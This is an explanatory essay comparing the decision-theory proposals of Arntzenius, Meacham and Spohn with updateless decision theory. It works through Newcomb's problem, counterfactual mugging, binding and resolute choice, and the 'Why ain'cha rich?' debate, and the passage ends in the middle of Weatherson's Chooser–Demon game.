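# Arntzenius, Meacham and Spohn on choosing by plan, compared with updateless decision theory

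## Acts, plans and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each of its options will bring about. In the standard theory, the agent takes one decision at a time, scores each available act by its current beliefs and desires, and chooses an act with the highest score. A rival idea is that the agent should score whole plans, which specify what to do in every situation it might face, and then do whatever the best plan prescribes for the situation it is in. (A plan is also called a strategy or policy.) The two methods nearly always agree in everyday life, but philosophers have found cases where they disagree and the difference is worth large sums of money. Many of these cases derive from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

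### Expected utility, evidential and causal

Decision theorists call the score of an act its expected utility. It has two ingredients. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent does A:

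EU(A) = Σ Cr(S if A) · u(A, S)

Here S runs over a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an example in which a student is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying scores 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She might object that whether she passes or fails, she will wish she had spent the time on fun, but that reasoning treats the result as fixed, when studying affects it.

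For the student, studying is evidence that she will pass and also a cause of her passing. The phrase "S if A" in the formula can track either relation, and the choice between them separates two theories. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), which is how likely S would be in the light of the news that the agent does A. Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out beside several others, the agent considers each hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and weights K by its plain, unconditional credence:

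Evidential: EU(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) · u(A, S)

Causal: EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) · u(A, K)

Robert Stalnaker suggested a causal reading in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978).

The physicist William Newcomb invented a case in which the two formulas give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if she foresaw two-boxing. Whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, and the agent knows all of this.

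| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent cares only about money, and values each dollar equally. The evidential calculation is then:

One box: 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000

The evidential agent takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% reliable.

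The causal agent reasons from the fact that the prediction has already been made. Let p be its credence that the opaque box is full. One-boxing scores p · 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores p · 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent does not have to settle on a value for p. Schwarz's chapter supports this with an imaginary friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would now pay more. She would signal "both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without receiving it. An agent who one-boxes goes against the advice of anyone who can see inside the box.

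Some cases with the same structure as Newcomb's problem are easier to imagine. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the chapter's example, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given not smoking. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2. An evidential agent therefore abstains, which looks like a mistake because smoking is a harmless pleasure and the agent already either has the gene or lacks it.

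Ellery Eells defended the evidential theory against such cases. He argued that an agent that notices its desire to smoke already has the bad news, and that acting on the desire adds nothing to it. He extended the argument to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of the choice and the prediction. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so it should two-box even by the evidential formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' reply that some agents don't know their beliefs and desires, or don't know how these produce their choices. The usual evidential verdict, to take one box, therefore assumes that the agent still learns something about the prediction from its choice.

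### The argument from riches

Both camps agree that one-boxers nearly always get a million and two-boxers nearly always get a thousand. One-boxers taunt their opponents by asking why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a million to take, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Gibbard and Harper had already argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, and their wealth is no sign that they chose correctly.

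Schwarz's chapter gives the analogy of two buttons labelled "dark" and "blonde". Blonde people who press "blonde" win a million, and dark-haired people who press "dark" win a thousand. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" wins a million, but a dark-haired player would gain nothing by pressing it.

Lewis did not expect this reply to convert anyone. He argued that a predictor could not do the reverse and pay a million for whichever choice is irrational by the *evidential* standard. Once the agent is convinced that the predictor pays richly for a certain choice, that choice has the higher evidential expected utility, which makes it evidentially rational and contradicts the setup. An evidential agent therefore never sees, when choosing, that the irrational option is the richly rewarded one. It can consistently deny that irrationality is ever rewarded in this way, and Lewis called the dispute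 a standoff.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow makes the disagreement more precise by imagining the game played many times. With the 99% predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue objects that the players have been facing different boxes, and asks how each choice would do over the *same* run of games. In the run that a two-boxer can expect, the opaque box is full once in a hundred games, so one-boxing would average $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the run that a one-boxer can expect, one-boxing would average $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether the money in the boxes is part of the agent's luck, which should be equalised before comparing results, or part of what the agent's way of choosing earns.

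Gibbard and Harper also replied with a version of the problem that differs only in that both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the contents before it chooses. If it sees the million, its credence that the box is full is 1 and remains 1 on the supposition of either act, so one-boxing has an evidential value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it sees an empty box, the values are $0 and $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes both boxes in either case, as the causal agent does. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. Before looking, followers of either theory can expect about $11,000, while someone who takes only one box whatever she sees can expect $990,000.

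Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* that the game has to exclude people whose dispositions would make any prediction wrong, such as those who would take one box if they saw it was empty and both if they saw it was full.

The taunt applies to evidential decision theorists too. Frank Arntzenius later added a series of baseball bets in which they expect to finish behind the causal theorists. Evidential theorists have a defence, which Gallow traces to Arif Ahmed. A player who sees an empty box and a player who sees a full one have different evidence and so face different choices, which means nobody should compare their winnings. The defence is consistent, but it covers only the moment after the player sees the boxes. Before then, the evidential agent had the same evidence as the determined one-boxer and could work out that its way of choosing would earn about $979,000 less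 than the one-boxer's.

Many people who favour one box seem to be moved by that earlier point of view. Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes were following evidential decision theory. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning, which was based on the value of committing to one box, also favoured taking one box when both are transparent. A single class is weak evidence about what people think, but neither standard theory captures this position.

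### Planning ahead

Causal decision theorists can partly agree with these students. They can accept that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming disposed to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. The best preparation then conflicts with the best act, as a small decision tree shows. In this version of the transparent-box problem, before the predictor examines the agent, the agent can pay $10,000 for a device that will later stop it from taking more than one box.

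```
Start
 ├─ Pay $10,000 for the device, so take one box later
 └─ Pay nothing; the predictor fills the boxes; look inside
      ├─ Million there:  take one  → $1,000,000
      │                  take both → $1,001,000
      └─ Box empty:      take one  → $0
                         take both → $1,000
```

At both later choice points, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. At the start the ranking is different, because the predictor will respond to what the agent is going to do. The plan "pay nothing, then take one box whatever is there" has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $980,000 for buying the device and $11,000 for "pay nothing, then take both whatever is there". Every act in the best plan is thus the worse option when the time comes to do it. Causal and evidential theorists agree on this ranking of the plans, since the agent chooses one before the predictor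 acts and so influences what the predictor does.

Buying the device is an example of *binding*, or irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. Binding, as the term is used here, gives the agent an extra option at the start but does not change how it chooses among options. An agent without a device has to deal with its later self in some other way.

A naïve agent sets out on the path that looks best without asking whether it will stay on that path. It declines the device, intending to take one box, then looks inside and takes both. It can expect $11,000.

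*Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's own later choices and planning around them. Working backwards through the tree, the sophisticated agent sees that it would take both boxes at either later point. It therefore rules out the $990,000 plan, which it would not carry out, compares the remaining $980,000 and $11,000, and buys the device. The economist Robert Strotz described this approach in the 1950s and called it consistent planning.

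*Resolute choice* means carrying out the plan adopted earlier. The resolute agent keeps its $10,000, looks inside, and takes one box because that was the plan. Its expected payoff is $990,000. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces these ideas with the traditional example of Ulysses. He would most like to sail past the Sirens untied and continue home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. His trouble comes from a change in what he wants, and it is natural to side with the earlier Ulysses against the bewitched one. The agent in front of the transparent boxes, however, wants money throughout. Only its evidence changes, and the new evidence is accurate, so it is much harder to explain why the agent should not let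 a true observation govern its choice.

That difficulty is behind the main objection to resolute choice. An agent who sees $1,001,000 and takes $1,000,000 seems to be acting against its own preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this makes sense. If the agent cares about honouring its plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, where ordinary expected utility will account for it. Otherwise, the agent has no evident reason to leave $1,000 behind. The entry therefore assumes that rational agents make sophisticated choices. To answer the objection, a defender of resolute choice needs a rule of choice by which leaving the $1,000 is rational.

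Meacham's paper contains a rule that an agent should follow the plan it would have committed to at the start. Arntzenius and Wolfgang Spohn also changed the standard theory in the same years. Arntzenius, in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (online in 2007, in print in 2008), required that a rational agent not foresee regretting its choice. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), argued that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. All three wrote outside LessWrong, the online forum where updateless decision theory took shape in 2009. Under that theory, an agent ranks plans by the credences it had before any evidence and follows the best plan whatever it has since observed.

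Updateless decision theory makes several changes at once, and comparing it with the three philosophers' proposals helps to separate them. Meacham's rule is the closest to updateless decision theory. Spohn's theory shares its verdict on Newcomb's problem, and reaches that verdict by revising the causal model. Arntzenius's rule does not rank plans at all and reaches consistency over time from the opposite direction, though readers often group him with the other two.

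## How updateless decision theory chooses

Updateless decision theory supplies the kind of rule that resolute choice lacked. It grew out of a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009 and called counterfactual mugging. The puzzle's recommended answer is even harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. A being called Omega, which never lies and predicts people almost perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails. Omega explains the arrangement, asks for the $100, and will never play the game with this agent again.

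### Counterfactual mugging by the numbers

If Omega's predictions are perfect, the two plans compare as follows before the toss:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. As with the transparent boxes, only the agent's evidence has changed, which lowers its credence in heads from 0.5 before the toss to 0.

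Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. The causal theorist refuses because paying now cannot affect what Omega would have done on heads. The evidential theorist refuses because they already know that the coin did not land heads. Paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have handed over the $10,000 on heads, but they give heads credence 0. An updateless agent pays, because paying on tails is part of the plan that was best by its prior, the credences it had before any evidence.

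LessWrong's topic page *Counterfactual Mugging* distinguishes two kinds of case in which updateless agents do well. In Newcomb's problem, the agent that takes one box usually gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays certainly loses $100, and it would have gained only if the coin had landed heads. Agreeing with updateless decision theory about Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't commit anyone to paying Omega.

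Omega's offer can look like a trick. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the same community, prefers a card game with a similar structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has an incentive to be honest, and he knows how Alice thinks. Once Alice has drawn a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob stays at p = 1/2. But if she shows all her low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. That plan costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for never showing a card, so an updateless Alice hides even her low cards.

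### Dai's first version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, was working on his own decision theory when Nesov posted the puzzle, and said in the discussion that he had no general theory under which the agent should pay. Wei Dai, another contributor, published such a theory that August in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

Dai describes the problem from the point of view of a decision algorithm S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S as a subroutine at certain points. To evaluate an output, S works out how the world-program would run if S returned that output on input X.

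For counterfactual mugging the world-program is short. In outline, with the coin's sides matched to Nesov's story, it is:

```
World(coin):
    the agent starts with $100
    on tails: if S("tails") = pay, subtract $100
    on heads: if Omega's forecast of S("tails") = pay, add $10,000
```

The value of S("tails") affects the outcome on both branches. On tails, it determines whether the agent hands over the money. On heads, nobody asks the agent for anything, but Omega's forecast depends on the same value. If S("tails") is "pay", the final balance is $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it is "refuse", the balance is $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

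Omega's forecast only needs to be slightly better than chance for paying to be better. Suppose the forecast is correct with probability a, whatever the agent would do. Paying is worth 0.5 · (−100) + 0.5 · a · 10,000, and refusing is worth 0.5 · (1 − a) · 10,000. Paying is better whenever a exceeds 0.505.

Dai's agent takes account of exact copies of S, any other program that is certain to give the same output, and programs whose output is more loosely related, such as one that returns only the first symbol of what S returns. Dai calls the results *logical consequences* of the choice. They include what every copy of the agent does and what every accurate predictor forecasts, wherever and whenever these exist. This requires no signal from the agent to Omega, just as two calculators can both show 12 for 5 + 7 without being connected.

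McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the rule into exact form. Let E be a complete history of how the world-programs run, and U(E) its utility. A function M, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that history E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y with the highest value of

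EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over all histories E. The probabilities depend on what the algorithm *would* return on input X. They are not conditional on X having arrived. Histories in which the agent never receives X therefore stay in the sum at full weight, and in counterfactual mugging the heads branch is one of them.

### When an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated

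An updateless agent can still act on what it sees, because a plan can prescribe different acts for different observations, and the best plan usually does. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best plan is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would give the same answers.

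Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show why the two agree in such cases. Let φ be the supposition that the agent responds in a certain way, and let o range over the observations it might make. By the ordinary laws of probability,

E(u | φ) = Σ Cr(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

where every probability comes from the prior. Each term is one branch of possibility. In the urn, the answer the agent gives after two red balls affects its score only if the first two balls are red. All the other terms are the same whatever the answer is, so ranking answers by the whole sum gives the same order as ranking them by that one branch. In counterfactual mugging, the response to tails changes the heads term as well, and the shortcut fails.

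In a variation by Demski and colleagues, whether an updateless agent uses its evidence depends on whether Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account. The stakes are now $10 and $100, the coin has an unknown bias with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. If Omega rewards the agent according to what it would have done after those same practice tosses, the best plan is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. If instead the chance of a reward equals the overall probability that the agent would pay, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it has seen, because being willing to pay after any particular run of tosses adds more to the expected reward than it costs.

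### Coordinating with oneself

Dai's rule of August 2009, now called UDT 1.0, selects one output for the input the agent has actually received. Dai had assumed that choosing separately for each input would produce the best overall plan, but published a counterexample in February 2010. In it, Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

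Copy 1 reasons that A is worth $10 times the probability that copy 2 chooses B. The copies have different inputs, so their outputs don't logically have to match or differ. If the agent's mathematical intuition treats the options alike, A and B are both worth $5 and copy 1 has to break a tie. Copy 2 runs the same algorithm and faces the same tie, so if the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

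Trouble can also arise without ties. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. Let r be its probability that it presses red on the other occasion. Pressing red has an expected payoff of 5r dollars and pressing green 10(1 − r), so the agent presses red if r is above 2/3. It may well reason the same way on both occasions and get $5 when it could have had $10. If the two occasions had looked identical, one output would have determined both presses, and the agent would have pressed green.

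*UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on the theory, compares this with a game between the versions of the agent that make different observations. The versions all want the same thing, but they can all make their best replies to one another and still end up with a worse combination of choices than they could have had. A 1.0 agent with suitable beliefs would avoid this outcome, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will have those beliefs.

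Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, makes the whole plan the object of choice. The agent sets its input aside, compares every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, and finds the one with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm looks up its actual input X only after it has chosen a mapping f, and then returns f(X). The numbered copies have four possible mappings. "1 takes A, 2 takes B" and "1 takes B, 2 takes A" each earn $10 for each copy, and the other two earn nothing. The two good mappings still tie, but this is harmless as long as the algorithm considers mappings in a fixed order. Both copies do the same calculation, choose the same mapping, and read different acts from it.

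The correction requires a lot of computation. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, and two acts available each time, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent might have to act. That makes 2 to the power 1,023 plans to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. UDT 1.1 defines a best plan, but no one could run it as written on a sizable problem.

### Three parts, and two related theories

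UDT 1.1 differs from causal decision theory in three ways, which can be adopted separately. The agent chooses a plan instead of an act. It ranks the options using the prior instead of its current credences. And it treats its choice as determining the output of a computation and everything that depends on that output, whereas causal decision theorists count only the effects of a particular act.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory adopts only the last of these three changes. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted later in August 2009, he summarized it as choosing as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out. His longer 2010 account represents that computation as a node in a causal diagram, with arrows to the agent's act and to any prediction of it. Setting the node to "one box" in Newcomb's problem changes both the prediction and the act, so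 the agent takes one box. But the agent still chooses an act based on its current beliefs. The LessWrong Wiki calls the theory's answer to counterfactual mugging undefined. Yudkowsky argued that an agent facing the same game repeatedly should pay, to improve its chance of getting the $10,000 next time, but causal theorists can accept that reasoning too.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Credences used | What the choice is taken to settle |
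|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | An act | Current | The effects of the act |
| Timeless decision theory | An act | Current | The output of a computation |
| UDT 1.0 | An act, for the observation made | Prior | The output of a computation |
| UDT 1.1 | A plan | Prior | The outputs of a computation for all inputs |

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017 as a successor that is also updateless. Its agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, and in the version they prefer, it compares whole plans. Schwarz, a critic of the theory, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their argument starts from the premise that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it serves the agent. They therefore side with the one-boxers in the argument from riches.

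Functional decision theory and UDT 1.1 are similar enough that people often use their names interchangeably, but they can differ in how they read "S if A" in the formula for expected utility. Yudkowsky has leaned towards a causal reading, in which the agent supposes that someone reached into the causal diagram and set the computation's output. Dai's original theory was evidential in spirit. M gives the probability of a history on the supposition that the algorithm returns a certain output, without using a causal diagram, and Demski and colleagues write the expected utility as an ordinary conditional expectation. Dai has since described the original theory as updateless, evidential and logical, but says he is confused about which reading is right.

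### Unfinished business

Dai pointed out two large gaps in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The mathematical intuition is a placeholder for a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics, and someone still has to translate what the agent cares about into preferences over programs. Dai later wrote that no one had found a rigorous formulation of the theory without serious open problems, and called it more a promising direction to explore than a finished decision theory.

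Demski and colleagues (2025) prove some results about one of the main attractions of updateless decision theory, that an updateless agent should not want to bind or rewrite itself. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. For any plan that includes rewriting oneself, some other plan produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, and by fairness it is worth just as much. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Nor would it spend $10,000 on a device that forces it to take one box, since it can take one box for free.

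The authors find this proof unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every act in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet foresee. They prove a similar theorem for UDT 1.0, whose agent does need that trust, but they need strong assumptions. One is that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as the value of the best option. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a personal site, weakens this assumption by letting the estimate fall short, provided that the average shortfall vanishes as the agent learns.

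A harder problem is that the prior of an agent with limited computing power contains nearly arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, because the agent has not yet had time to think. Following the plan that looked best by those beliefs could be disastrous. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as if it had updated wherever that is an advantage, as in the first version of the practice-toss example. They offer conjectures about how to achieve this, but no theorem.

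Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) relaxes the commitment to a single prior. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates a fallback value for each, which is how well it would do under that hypothesis if it updated normally. It then picks the plan that maximises the product of the gains over these fallback values, as in a bargain between parties who can each walk away. The choice depends on how the agent divides its prior. If one hypothesis covers both sides of Omega's coin, paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the agent $100 below its fallback value under tails, so there is no bargain and the agent keeps its money.

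## Arntzenius: a rational agent should not foresee regret

An updateless agent that pays Omega after tails takes a pure loss by its current credences, and it could foresee this before the toss. Frank Arntzenius treats such foresight as a sign that something has gone wrong. *No Regrets*, his 2008 paper, requires that rational people never make a decision they can already tell they will regret. He calls this central requirement Piaf's maxim, after the singer Edith Piaf.

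Arntzenius argues that followers of both standard theories break the maxim. Evidential theorists can foresee that they will change their minds when they learn more about the world. Causal theorists sometimes foresee that they will change their minds as soon as they have decided, whatever they decide. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, warns against conflating these objections, since only the objection to evidential theory uses the principle Arntzenius calls Desire Reflection.

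### Desire Reflection

Desire Reflection requires that the present desirability of an option equal the expected value of its future desirability. If D(A) is how desirable the agent finds option A at a given time, then

D_now(A) = Σ Cr_now(D_later(A) = r) · r

where the sum runs over the values r that A might come to have. Someone who thinks it equally likely that she will later value a trip at 10 or at 4 should value it at 7 now. The principle is modelled on one about belief, which Bas van Fraassen had called Reflection: a present credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later.

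The unrestricted principle is too strong. Ulysses foresees that he will want to stay with the Sirens, but that gives him no reason to want it now. Arntzenius's case against the evidential theory needs only a weak form of the principle, which applies when the agent's evaluations change solely because she updates her credences on new information.

His example is Mary, who faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Her evidential values are:

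One box: 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9

Both boxes: 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 1 = 2

Now suppose Mary gets to look inside the opaque box. If she sees $10, taking one box is worth 10 to her and taking both is worth 11. If she sees nothing, the values are 0 and 1. Either way, she will then find taking both boxes better by 1. She knows this before she looks, while she still finds taking one box better by 7.

No credence about what she will see can reconcile the two rankings. If p is her credence that the box is full, the later value of taking one box is 10p on average, and the later value of taking both is 10p + 1. To match her present values, p would have to be 0.9 for one box, which she now values at 9, and 0.1 for both, which she now values at 2.

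Arntzenius supports the principle by comparing the later Mary to a better-informed friend. If Mary changes only by learning, her later self wants the same things and knows more. People ordinarily defer to such a friend. Mary already knows what this friend will prefer, so she needn't wait for the friend to look. The friend in Schwarz's chapter, who helped to fill the boxes, gives the same advice for the same reason.

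An evidential theorist has a reply, though. By the law of probability that Demski and colleagues use to break up an expected value by observations,

V(A) = Σ Cr(E | A) · V(A given E)

where V is evidential value and E runs over what Mary might see. For one box this gives 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, and for both boxes 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 1 = 2. Mary's present values therefore *are* averages of her later values, if she weights each observation by its probability conditional on the act. Desire Reflection has her use the same weights for every act. Whether the weights should vary with the act is what evidential and causal theorists disagreed about to begin with. I think this makes the principle weak as a weapon against convinced evidential theorists, and the friend has to do most of the persuading.

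### Why causal utilities pass

A causal agent satisfies the weak principle, and the proof is short. It starts from Lewis's formula, in which K runs over the causal situations the agent might be in:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · u(A, K)

If she learns E, her credences change and the utilities of the outcomes stay put:

U_E(A) = Σ Cr(K | E) · u(A, K)

When we average over everything she might learn, the weight on each K is Σ Cr(E) · Cr(K | E), which equals Cr(K). The average of U_E(A) is therefore U(A). Before Mary looks, one box is worth 10p to her and both boxes are worth 10p + 1. These are also the averages of the values she will assign after looking.

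The proof works because the act and the causal situation together determine the outcome, so new evidence cannot change u(A, K). Suppose Mary instead used a single coarse hypothesis that covered both the full and the empty box. To value an act under that hypothesis, she would need the probability that the box is full given the act. Her causal utilities would then be 9 and 2, the evidential values, and she would violate the principle as the evidential agent does.

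Arntzenius's weak principle also requires the causal situation to be the same at both times. Before the predictor has examined Mary, her disposition to take one box or two can still influence the prediction, and a causal agent then values being a one-boxer at 9 and being a two-boxer at 2. After the prediction, she prefers two boxes by a margin of 1. Her ranking reverses because she has lost influence as well as gained information, so the principle doesn't cover the reversal. This exemption is sizable, and it includes the reversal that made the plan in the transparent-box tree so hard to carry out.

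### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius also used foreseeable losses to answer the argument from riches, in which one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich. He wanted a case in which causal theorists could ask evidential theorists the same question. Lewis had shown that a predictor can't simply reward whatever is irrational by the evidential standard, so the case had to be indirect.

The Yankees and the Red Sox are to play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent must place one of two bets:

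| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose the bet, but not which team will win.

Without the announcement, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−2) = $0.70 and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. With the announcement, an evidential agent reasons that if she has heard she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1, and if she has heard she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses $1 and the Yankees bet loses $2. So she bets on the Red Sox every time. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. A causal agent reasons that the announcement has no influence on the game, so she keeps betting on the Yankees and can expect a net gain of $7.

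The bets have the same structure as Mary's boxes. Before the announcement, the evidential agent prefers betting on the Yankees by $1.40, but she knows that after the announcement she will prefer betting on the Red Sox by $1, whatever she hears.

The causal agent's $7 depends on an assumption about how she reasons. Suppose she knows that she always bets on the Yankees, and she hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, and by causal reasoning she should then switch and collect $2. But if she would switch whenever she heard "lose", no correct announcement would be possible before a game that the Red Sox were about to win. She would back the Yankees and lose if she heard "win", and back the Red Sox and win if she heard "lose". Meacham excludes from the game anyone whose dispositions would make the set-up impossible. The agent who earns $7 is therefore one who stays 90%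 confident that the Yankees will win whatever she hears, and who doesn't combine the announcement with what she knows about her own habits.

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and so fails as an argument against the evidential theory. The preprint by Ahmed and Price (2011) links this objection to Michael Dummett's discussion of whether anyone could coherently believe they can affect the past. Dummett argued that no one can coherently hold three beliefs together: that an act is in one's power, that it is correlated with some earlier event, and that one can find out whether the event happened independently of what one intends to do. The bettor comes close to holding all three, since she learns whether she will win her bet while still thinking she is free to bet either way.

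Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages returns over the wrong population of acts. This might matter because the comparison changes when the bets are sorted by what the bettor has heard. Bets on the Red Sox earn more than bets on the Yankees when the bettor has heard "win", and lose less when the bettor has heard "lose". Yankees bettors do better only when the two groups are pooled, because they hear "win" in nine games out of ten and Red Sox bettors hear it in one out of ten. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

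In his later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argued that for the bets, as for the transparent boxes, only returns that the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses should count. Schwarz grants that the evidential bettor never does foreseeably worse in this sense. But he objects that judging a rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, computed with ordinary conditional probabilities, is only a check on whether the rule agrees with evidential decision theory. The argument from riches would then have that theory as a premise. Schwarz prefers to compare agents for whom everything outside their control is the same, but he admits that he has no neutral justification for that either. He thinks every version of the argument begs the question.

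Meacham's reply on behalf of the evidential theorist is simpler. If an evidential agent can bind herself before the first announcement, she will compare $0.70 with −$0.70, commit to the Yankees, and earn the same $7 as the causal agent. Only evidential agents who can't bind themselves will then lose money. Meacham took the idea of excusing a theory on such grounds from an earlier paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. The same excuse wouldn't protect a causal agent from the original argument from riches, because in some versions of Newcomb's problem the prediction is made before the agent is born, so she can't bind herself in time. But Meacham himself rejects the excuse, because an agent who could bind herself would face a different problem, and how she would do there is irrelevant to how well the theory guides someone who can't. By that standard, the bets do count against evidential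 decision theory.

A more recent example avoids the infallible announcement. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game between a Chooser and a Demon. Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly picks Up or Down. Demon, who has already predicted what Chooser would do after heads and after tails, sees the pick and guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants to guess correctly and flips a coin of its own when the pick is uninformative or surprising. Chooser's payoffs are:

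| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

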